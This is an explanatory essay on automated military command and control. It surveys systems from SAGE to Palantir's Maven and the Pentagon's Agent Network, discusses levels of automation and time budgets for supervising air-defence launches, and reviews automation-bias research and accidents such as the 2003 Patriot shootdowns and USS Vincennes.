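# Automated military command and control: how it is designed, why it needs redundancy, and how it fails

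## What automated command and control does today

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment by which a commander learns what is happening, decides, and directs forces. It includes, for example, the telephone line from an observation post, the officer who answers it, and the rule for which units she may order to fire. In automated command and control, computers do some of this work, from drawing aircraft on a map to launching missiles at them. Because the term covers such different uses, people who argue about it in public are often talking about different systems.

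Engineers and officers divide the work into a decision chain of sensing, identifying, deciding, acting, and checking the result. Military writers often call it the kill chain when it ends in a strike. People tend to forget the last step, but a crew needs to know whether its first interceptor hit before it can know whether to launch a second. Information and orders pass along the chain through decision nodes. A decision node is a headquarters, computer or software agent (a program that works through a task of several steps on its own) that receives information and issues or recommends orders. A node can be a brigade staff of forty people or a server in a locked container.

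The chain can fail through a missed action, such as failing to intercept a missile, or a wrong action, such as shooting down an airliner. Adjusting a system to make one of these failures rarer usually makes the other more common, unless the system also gets better information.

### Where the person stands

Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for Australia's defence department, tied the usual terms for human supervision to the loop of sensing, thinking and acting that a machine repeats. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each significant action. An air-defence console might mark an incoming aircraft and propose a launcher, then wait for an officer to press a key before firing. With a human on the loop, the machine needs no approval, but someone watches and can stop it. A ship's gun in automatic mode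 fires on any incoming object that fits its preset limits, unless the watch officer sees something wrong and stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the machine's actions or watches to stop them once it is running. The clearest example is a sea mine, which, once laid, fires when the right sort of hull passes over it.

The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer at the console is distracted, or the line to her goes dead, the missile battery does not fire, so the likely error is a missed action. The automatic gun fires even if the officer beside it is distracted, so the likely error is a wrong action. The labels do not always make this difference clear. Pilling's glossary places the supervisor of a "supervised autonomy" system outside the loop, although that person is watching in order to override the system, a role most writers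 call "on the loop". It is therefore better to specify what a system does when the person does nothing than to rely on a label.

The sea mine also shows that a weapon can operate without a human in the loop and still be simple. Pilling used "automatic" for rigid machines with few inputs, such as simple traffic lights, in which each combination of inputs and internal state has one predefined output. He used "autonomous" for systems that have to cope with much more uncertain surroundings, and noted that the literature has no single accepted definition of the word. He also distinguished two abilities that often occur together. Firing autonomy is the ability to open fire without recourse to a human, and target selection autonomy is the freedom to choose targets by the machine's own estimate of their military value. The automatic gun has firing autonomy but very little target selection autonomy.

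### Software that fuses, recommends or orders

Systems also differ in what their software does. Fusion software merges reports from many sources into one picture. Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) gives a modest example. US forces have had trouble seeing their own positions on a map because the navigation data comes from several sources. The company Palantir offered software that combines the data, a task that doesn't involve recommending what anyone should do.

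Recommending software proposes a course of action, a worked-out plan that the commander receives as one option. It might pair a target with an aircraft and a bomb. Ordering software sends the instruction to the weapon or unit without waiting for a person. An ordering system effectively becomes a recommending one if a person must approve its instructions, and removing the approval step from a recommending system does the reverse, sometimes with very little change to the code.

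Software can greatly influence the outcome even if, as manufacturers and ministries often assure the public, it only recommends and a person has the authority to decide. If the fusion step labels a bus as a missile launcher, the recommending step will produce a sensible plan for striking a launcher. The officer who approves the plan sees a tidy option with a weapon already assigned, although the mistake was made two steps earlier, during fusion.

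### From SAGE to joint networks

The US Air Force built the first large system of this kind, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), in the 1950s. It grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on defending North America against Soviet bombers, and its first direction centre began work in 1958. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to the centres, where IBM computers the size of a building floor turned them into tracks on a screen. Operators picked out a track with a light gun, identified it and assigned an interceptor. The computer then calculated the course to the bomber and could send steering instructions to the aircraft by radio. SAGE therefore fused information and issued orders of a kind, but it issued them only after a person had made the assignment.

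Automation went further in ship and missile defence, because a missile flying just above the waves may leave a crew less than a minute to respond. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy took to sea around 1980, searches, tracks and fires by itself when the crew sets it to automatic. Aegis, the radar and missile system that followed on American cruisers in 1983, has several modes the captain can choose from. In the most automatic mode, the ship engages any track that fits rules the crew entered beforehand, unless somebody intervenes. The Patriot system does something similar on land. People still make the decision in these modes, but they make it when they write the rules, when they have plenty of time but don't know what will appear on the radar.

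The third step was to join systems together. SAGE and Aegis each had one job and a known set of sensors. The Pentagon's current concept, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to connect any sensor to any suitable weapon across the services and with allies. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this exists. In February 2024 the department announced that it had delivered a "minimum viable capability" but declined to give details, Defense News reported. Palantir described its Maven software as a contributor to the concept.

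### Maven Smart System

Maven is the best-documented large system in use today. It began in April 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then expanded the project into a full command-and-control platform. The company says that Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes which weapon platform and munition to assign to each target. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and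 approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Maven has spread quickly. The 2024 contract, worth up to $480 million, covered five of the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that are each responsible for a region or a function. By March 2026 the military was using Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened it to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training meeting, and that a Maven application had replaced the Corps' manual process for filing situation reports. The Army's new command system, Next Generation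 Command and Control, also relies on Palantir for part of its data layer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

Published figures for Maven's total users conflict. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 at the earlier date. But Palantir's chief technology officer told a congressional committee in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. Perhaps one figure covers accounts and the other covers people who log in regularly. Many users now do no targeting work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

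On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, the status that gives a project its own protected line in the long-term budget. The Pentagon has ordered the change, which Feinberg expected to take effect by 30 September 2026. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office and put the Army in charge of future contracts. Maven has used Anthropic's language model Claude, but the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over permitted uses, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

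The war with Iran is Maven's largest reported test. Terrill reported defence officials' claim that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of early 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing SpaceNews, reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to dispute that the military used Maven in the campaign, but it is unclear how much the software contributed. Planners keep lists of fixed sites in peacetime, and the official total does not separate targets that Maven found from those it only displayed and passed along. The total also does not include a count of wrong identifications.

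The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The official Iran figure works out at about 21 targets an hour, so something other than the software limited the pace, possibly aircraft, munitions, human review or the number of worthwhile targets. Tom's Hardware also relayed a report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war. Nobody has shown that the capacity and staffing claims hold at the same time, but if they did, 20 people checking 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 72 seconds for each one, with no breaks. A person would still approve every strike, but a reviewer of such a system would have to ask what anyone can check in that time.

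### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, launched a project that further shortens the time between intelligence and recommendation. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Stanley's office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the underlying command-and-control software, and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supplies the technology that coordinates the agents.

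The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By that description, it is software that makes recommendations, with a human in the loop. But the department owns the system and described it this way on launch day, before the testing and evaluation it had promised. The claim also depends on what "select" means. An agent that reads thousands of reports and gives a commander three options has not chosen a target in the legal sense, but it has filtered out other possibilities before she could consider them.

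Agent Network's charter is broader than the launch statement might suggest. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* lists it as one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the January 2026 AI strategy, with a scope that runs from campaign planning to the kill chain. This is consistent with the assurance about targets, but that assurance describes the system as launched, and a later version could differ while staying within the charter.

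### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new US headquarters for drones and robotic systems. The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its target date is 1 October 2027 and that it needs legislation from Congress. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing to set it up. In a statement of 21 October, the Pentagon also gave the team the task of testing a way to buy equipment that links developers directly with front-line units, according to Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026).

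The United States rarely creates combatant commands. It has 11, and the newest, Space Command, dates from 2019 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command expanded over several months. In April Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, a smaller body under an existing one. The department was also asking for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million (Inside Government Contracts). By June the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill included a full command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In mid-October Hegseth added that each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss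 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The start-up money is to come from a budget bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

Despite the similar name, the planned national command is separate from the much smaller Autonomous Warfare Command that U.S. Southern Command, the regional command for Latin America, set up in April 2026 (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). For someone who specifies command-and-control software, the national command matters mainly as a future customer. Its public aims are to buy drones in quantity and adapt them quickly. Hegseth has not said how much authority the drones' software should have.

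### Systems in other countries

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025. The purchase is publicly documented, but there is much less public evidence of how the alliance uses the software in operations.

Ukraine has the most combat experience with automated command and control, but its operations are only partly automated. Its forces share a digital map, Delta, which is fusion software. Tom's Hardware reports that Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. The analysis also stresses that today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to a human operator, who flies the machine, identifies the target and fires. Most of them are useless once jamming or terrain cuts that link. Manufacturers advertise drones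 that can finish an attack without the link, and such drones have seen some use, but sales claims are weak evidence of how many there are or how well they work.

Israel's Iron Dome has intercepted rockets since 2011. Its control computer estimates where each rocket will land, so that the crew can ignore those heading for open ground. The Israeli military has also acknowledged a system called the Gospel, which helps its analysts produce targets. The role of a third system, Lavender, is disputed. In 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that it had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers often checked a name for only about 20 seconds. The military denied using a system that identifies militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

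China's military doctrine on automation is well documented, but little is confirmed about its practice. Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare for years, and the Pentagon's annual reports describe a Chinese concept for using networks and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. Neither proves that China has fielded an equivalent of Maven. Chinese officers do, however, publish close studies of the American system. In October 2026 the armed forces' newspaper ran *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its shift to intelligent warfare") on its website, 中国军网. Its two writers, citing foreign press reports, credited Maven with cutting the kill chain to minutes in the Iran campaign and with a role in the American operation in Venezuela. They also wrote that Maven's recognition gets worse under jamming, in cities and against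 camouflage, that its output swamps commanders, that sharing between allies is fragile, and that classified data is stored in one place. They published no measurements and have an obvious interest in finding fault, but their list is useful because it shows where a possible opponent would start looking for weaknesses.

### Redundancy and the central node

Storing everything in one place creates a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. A shared power cable can also be one, as can a colonel who is the only person allowed to authorise a launch. Redundancy means having more than one component able to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. SAGE used the simplest kind of redundancy. Each direction centre had two computers, and one stood by while the other ran the air battle.

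Modernisation can remove redundancy without anyone deciding to. Stanley counted "six, eight, ten" older systems that Maven has replaced (first reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton, 2026). Analysts benefit because they no longer copy data from one screen to another, but a headquarters with ten clumsy tools could still use the other nine when one failed. Marines who now file their situation reports through Maven will need another way to file them when Maven is down, and they will need to have practised it.

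A central node also attracts attack. If twenty dispersed launchers depend on one control centre, an enemy can disable them all by destroying it instead of finding and hitting each launcher, so the enemy will commit substantial resources to attacking it. The centre is also easier to find because every sensor and weapon has to communicate with it, and radio traffic, cables and antennas reveal its position. If it also holds the data, spies and hackers have as much reason to target it as missile crews do. SAGE faced this problem early because its direction centres stood above ground, and once the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles, it could hope to destroy them before the first bomber arrived. During the 1960s the Air Force added Back-Up Interceptor Control, a set of smaller centres at radar stations that could take over if a direction centre went silent.

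### A base with 120 seconds

A hypothetical air base has three sensors watching its approaches, three decision nodes and a battery of interceptors. A fast object appears at the edge of coverage, 120 seconds from impact. In that time, the base must confirm that the object is real, identify it, decide how to respond, launch an interceptor, wait for it to reach the target, and check the result in case a second shot is possible, so it has much less than two minutes to decide.

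Suppose that all three sensors report to node 1, while nodes 2 and 3 only display what node 1 sends them. Node 1 is then a single point of failure. If it fails at second 10, the other two screens go dark while the object is still approaching. Connecting every sensor to every node takes nine links instead of three and removes that weakness, but the nodes can now classify the same object differently. Suppose that at second 50, nodes 1 and 2 classify the object as a missile, while node 3 classifies it as a civilian aircraft that has strayed off course. The duty officer has 70 seconds left, most of which the interceptor needs.

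## Choosing which decisions to automate and how people supervise them

The system's designers largely determined months earlier what the duty officer at the base can do about the split classification. They chose which steps the machines complete without her, which they refer to her, and what happens if she doesn't answer. It is better to make these choices separately for each step in the decision chain than to make one choice for the whole system, as designers sometimes do when they write "human in the loop" in the specification. A base can sensibly let software merge radar tracks unsupervised and still require an officer's key press before a launch.

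### Levels of automation

Engineers usually describe these choices with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full list of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. Afterwards it always informs the person at level 7, informs them if asked at level 8, and informs them at level 9 only if the software rates the action worth reporting. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. For a weapon, the line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6.

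Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different level. They advised automating gathering and analysis heavily where the software is reliable, and keeping the choice of action at a lower level where a wrong choice would have serious consequences. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, reached much the same division from military doctrine. They started from US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that machines will keep speeding up every step except deciding, which will still need a human on the loop.

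Experiments give this advice some support. In *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), volunteers identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some received a computer's identification of the aircraft, and others received its recommendation about what to do. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong identifications did. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern with 18 people in a simulated targeting task. A 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments, found that the danger arises when automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action. A likely reason is that people who are told only what an object seems to be have to look at the evidence to work out a response, while people who are told what to do can skip that work.

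For a buyer, heavy automation of the early steps is a good choice only if those steps work well. In the 2007 experiment, people with the less reliable version of the software did badly with both kinds of help.

### Setting a level for each step

For each step, a designer has to weigh the time available, whether the crew can undo a mistake, and how much harm a wrong action would do. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) compares two decisions about hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. When a salvo is approaching, doing nothing is so dangerous that full machine control may be worth the risk of error. Approving one's own hypersonic attack requires political and military context more than speed. The missiles are equally fast in both cases, so their speed alone doesn't determine how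 much to automate.

Whether to automate targeting also depends on where the weapon will be used. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepted that weapons which select and engage targets by themselves may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but opposed them in close combat on the ground. He drew on his experience leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters in the same place, so he gave permission to fire. The fire hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The incident shows that an officer can be wrong even when several reports agree. It is an odd example to use in defence of human judgement, because a human made the error, and Ramos concedes that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

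Applied to the base, these considerations might give the settings below.

| Step | Can the crew undo a mistake? | Cost of a mistake | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: merge tracks from three sensors | Yes, with the next radar readings | Low, unless it passes unnoticed into later steps | Automatic, with the separate tracks still available |
| Identifying: missile, aircraft or clutter | Yes, until launch | High, because the launch decision rests on it | Automatic label, with its evidence and any disagreement between nodes on screen |
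| Deciding: launch or hold | Only until the interceptor leaves | An airliner, or the base | One suggestion, which the officer must approve (level 5) |
| Acting: aim and guide the interceptor | Briefly, if the crew can destroy it in flight | Low, if the decision was right | Automatic, with an abort key |
| Checking: did it hit? | Usually | A wasted interceptor or a missed second chance | Automatic estimate, with the officer approving any further launch |

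The list should also include actions short of firing. The system should sound the shelter alarm without human approval as soon as one node reports a possible missile, because the alarm causes little disruption and the crew can cancel it. Turning a radar towards the object can be automated for the same reasons. Moving a launcher from standby to ready can be riskier, because in some modes it can be the last step before firing.

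In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, Alberts (2017) treats both automation and autonomy as the delegation of decision rights to machines, and asks organisations to consider each delegation explicitly. A specification would therefore name the decision, the officer who delegated it, the conditions under which the machine holds it, and how a person takes it back. Alberts also reports case studies and anecdotes in which commanders believed their chosen command arrangement was working as intended when a different one had taken over. The crew therefore needs to see the current setting on the console as well as in the manual.

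### A budget of 55 seconds

Level 5 is useful only if the officer has time to approve. Suppose the sensors and nodes take 20 seconds to classify the object, messages between sensors, nodes and launchers take 5, and the interceptor flies for 40. That leaves the officer 55 of the original 120 seconds. Suppose also that she needs 30 seconds for a proper review, in which she compares the object's path with civil flight plans and reads why the nodes chose their labels. She then has time to finish only one review.

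If six objects appear together, the base needs six qualified supervisors awake and at a console, or a different rule. One supervisor can finish (T − F) / r reviews, rounded down, where T is the warning time, F is the fixed time and r is the time each review takes. Because of the rounding, a small change in any of these times can add or remove a whole review.

| Time per review | Reviews one supervisor can finish in 55 seconds | Supervisors needed for six tracks |
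|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 6 |
| 27 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| 18 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| 9 seconds | 6 | 1 |

Taking three seconds off each review halves the number of supervisors needed, so a clearer screen may be a better buy than a faster computer. Delays increase the number needed. If classification took 46 seconds instead of 20, only 29 seconds would remain, and nobody could finish a review. The officer with the split vote learns of the disagreement at second 50, and the interceptor has to leave at about second 80, so she has just enough time for one review. A base that wants time for a second shot has even less time for judgement. Allowing 5 seconds to check the first result and another 40 for flight would leave 10 seconds, or slightly more because the object would be closer by then.

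The nine seconds in the bottom row of the table are probably enough to read a label and press a key, but not to find out whether the label is right. That option is still tempting for anyone short of staff.

The six supervisors are necessary only if the six objects arrive together. If one arrived every 30 seconds, a single person could handle them all. An attacker can work this out too, and will try to make the missiles arrive at once.

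Several other rules are possible. The officer could approve a whole raid with one decision if the objects are flying together and look alike. The system could set aside objects that will land on empty ground, as Iron Dome does, leaving fewer for her to review. Or the base could move to level 6, so that the system fires unless she objects. But with six tracks, she would examine only one before the deadline, and the other five interceptors would launch without review. The specification would describe her as on the loop for all six, even though she would effectively be out of the loop for those five.

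A reasonable compromise is to have two settings and switch between them according to the number of tracks. While there are enough supervisors to handle the tracks, they must approve each launch. When there are too many tracks, the system may fire by itself, but only at objects whose speed and path no airliner could match. Simpson and colleagues favour adaptive arrangements of this kind over a fixed division of work. Two settings are probably enough. Alberts describes NATO experiments in which organisations with two well-chosen command arrangements did almost as well as those with three or more, although the experiments concerned ways of organising command, not launch modes. An enemy can trigger any automatic switch by sending cheap decoys, so an officer should authorise the change in advance for a limited period, and the console should announce it loudly.

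### The DASH experiments

Software can also shorten the work that comes before a person's review. In 2025, the US Air Force tried to measure this in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments near Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada. Six companies and an Air Force team built planning tools in a couple of weeks, and military crews worked on the same problems with and without the tools.

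DASH 2, held that summer, covered the choice of a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that an algorithm took roughly 8 seconds to produce 10 courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce 3, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that some of the algorithm's plans weren't fully workable. For instance, a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor on a day when cloud would blind it. Claude partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and he expected people to keep checking plans for the foreseeable future.

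The Air Force's own account was more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article from the public affairs office of the wing involved, Henley stated that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That is encouraging for the developers, but about three in ten of that tool's recommendations were invalid as tested.

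The article also reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, a person would need two and a half hours to review the solutions to one problem, so the software would have to rank them and show only the best few. The 8 seconds that Claude quoted also covers only the time to generate plans, not the time for someone to check for clouds.

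DASH 3, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, or protecting a disabled ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best machine's solutions were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said the tools could produce plans in under a minute and that his team saw no hallucinations (confident but false outputs).

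The 97 and 48 percent figures are less comparable than they look, because the higher one is for the best tool and the lower one is for the human participants in general. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human team. Ohlund acknowledged several other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The winning company had prepared the data by hand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people read about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, then worked under deliberate stress on problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified approximations of the real networks and data.

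DASH 2 had shown that weather was a cause of unworkable plans. The simulation could not represent weather fully, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the fault. The Air Force also judged its own experiment, and it wants money for the programme that the experiment supports.

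The finding on speed seems solid, since the machines would still be much faster even if the timing were badly wrong. The finding on quality is much weaker. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The experiments matter less for the air base than the headlines suggest, because its crew is choosing between launching and holding and has few plans to write.

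### Automation bias

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, arrived sceptical of the tools and left trusting them more. She described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been justified, but trust that grows through pleasant experience can exceed what a tool's reliability warrants. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

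Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simplified flying task that required watching several gauges. Some students also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer occasionally gave no prompt when the gauges showed a problem. In those cases, students with the computer responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed the recommendation. The same group later found that adding a second crew member did not reduce such errors, so seating two officers at one console may not fix the problem.

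*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) is the largest military study. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer and could then change it, in most versions of the test after receiving advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence in themselves, and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected the results. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake, so the results are a better guide to whom to train than to how a trained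 crew would behave. A single introductory course might even move officers from mildly distrusting AI to relying on it too much.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a strike decision. Participants saw a rapid series of images, had to remember which ones showed enemies and which showed civilians, and then decided whether to fire. A robot commented on each choice and disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their answer, and their accuracy fell considerably.

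*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest trial with a clear design, which comes from medicine. The researchers randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 percent on average and the second about 73 percent. The trial was small, and a doctor reading a case has far more time than an air-defence crew. Still, the errors lowered scores even though the doctors had professional knowledge, recent training and permission to ignore the machine.

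People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone described a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Supervisors who reject good warnings fail to act when they should, so telling crews to be suspicious is not a solution. Crews need practice on cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong, with prompt feedback, and a screen that lets them tell which is which.

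### Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a track that their system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It seemed to be heading for their radar. The track was a British Tornado returning to base, but its identification equipment did not send the reply that would have marked it as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to the headquarters that could have given them a wider picture. They fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threats in Iraq, and that the crew's training had dealt with generic threats and neglected false alarms.

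Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, apparently intending only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. The system was in its automatic firing mode, so it fired without a separate order.

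In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties around them.

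The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of error on 3 July 1988. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The Airbus climbed along a civil air route and transmitted a civilian code. An operator also attributed a military code to the airliner, probably because he had left his equipment reading signals from the airfield after the airliner had moved on. Crew members began calling it an F-14 fighter, and in the final minutes some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

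Recordings from the ship's Aegis system showed that the system had tracked the aircraft as climbing throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

The Patriot crews would have done better to doubt their system, but the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe theirs, so neither always giving the person the last word nor always following the software would have saved both the Tornado and Flight 655. The accidents don't show that people and machines are equally unreliable, because both crews had little time and the evidence that could have corrected the error was missing or hard to see. The large displays on Vincennes did not show altitude, so the crew had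 to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts also think that a change of track numbers led crew members to look up the altitude of a different aircraft. If they are right, the system's design was partly to blame for the crew's error.

The screen at the base should therefore show whether the object is climbing or descending, how old each identification signal is, and which measurements each node used to label it. When node 3 labels the object differently from the other two nodes, the officer should see why in a few words, such as "on civil route, climbing". Seeing only a two-to-one vote would encourage her to follow the majority without checking why node 3 differed.

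### The case for speed and the fragility trap

Military advocates of automation often begin with Boyd's loop, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, then repeats. If two opponents are equally capable, the faster one changes the situation before the slower one has finished responding, so the slower one's decisions no longer fit the circumstances. The case is even simpler for missile defence, where a correct decision at second 90 is useless if the interceptor had to launch by second 80.

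The Pentagon's newest targeting doctrine extends the argument well beyond missile defence. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved the document in April 2026 without releasing it. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". On the ten-level scale, this is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but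 that statement describes present practice, as does the assurance about Agent Network.

Simpson and colleagues gave the best-known reply and called the danger a "fragility trap". They argue that automating a complicated but well-understood task makes command faster, and this success encourages commanders to automate more. Eventually the software takes over decisions that require context, such as whether an enemy's movement is an exercise or the start of a war. Because it has learned from past or simulated events, it performs well in familiar situations but may fail in new ones, quickly and with high confidence. An opponent will try to create such new situations. Automation therefore improves the command system's routine performance while making it less reliable in the rare crises for which the country maintains it.

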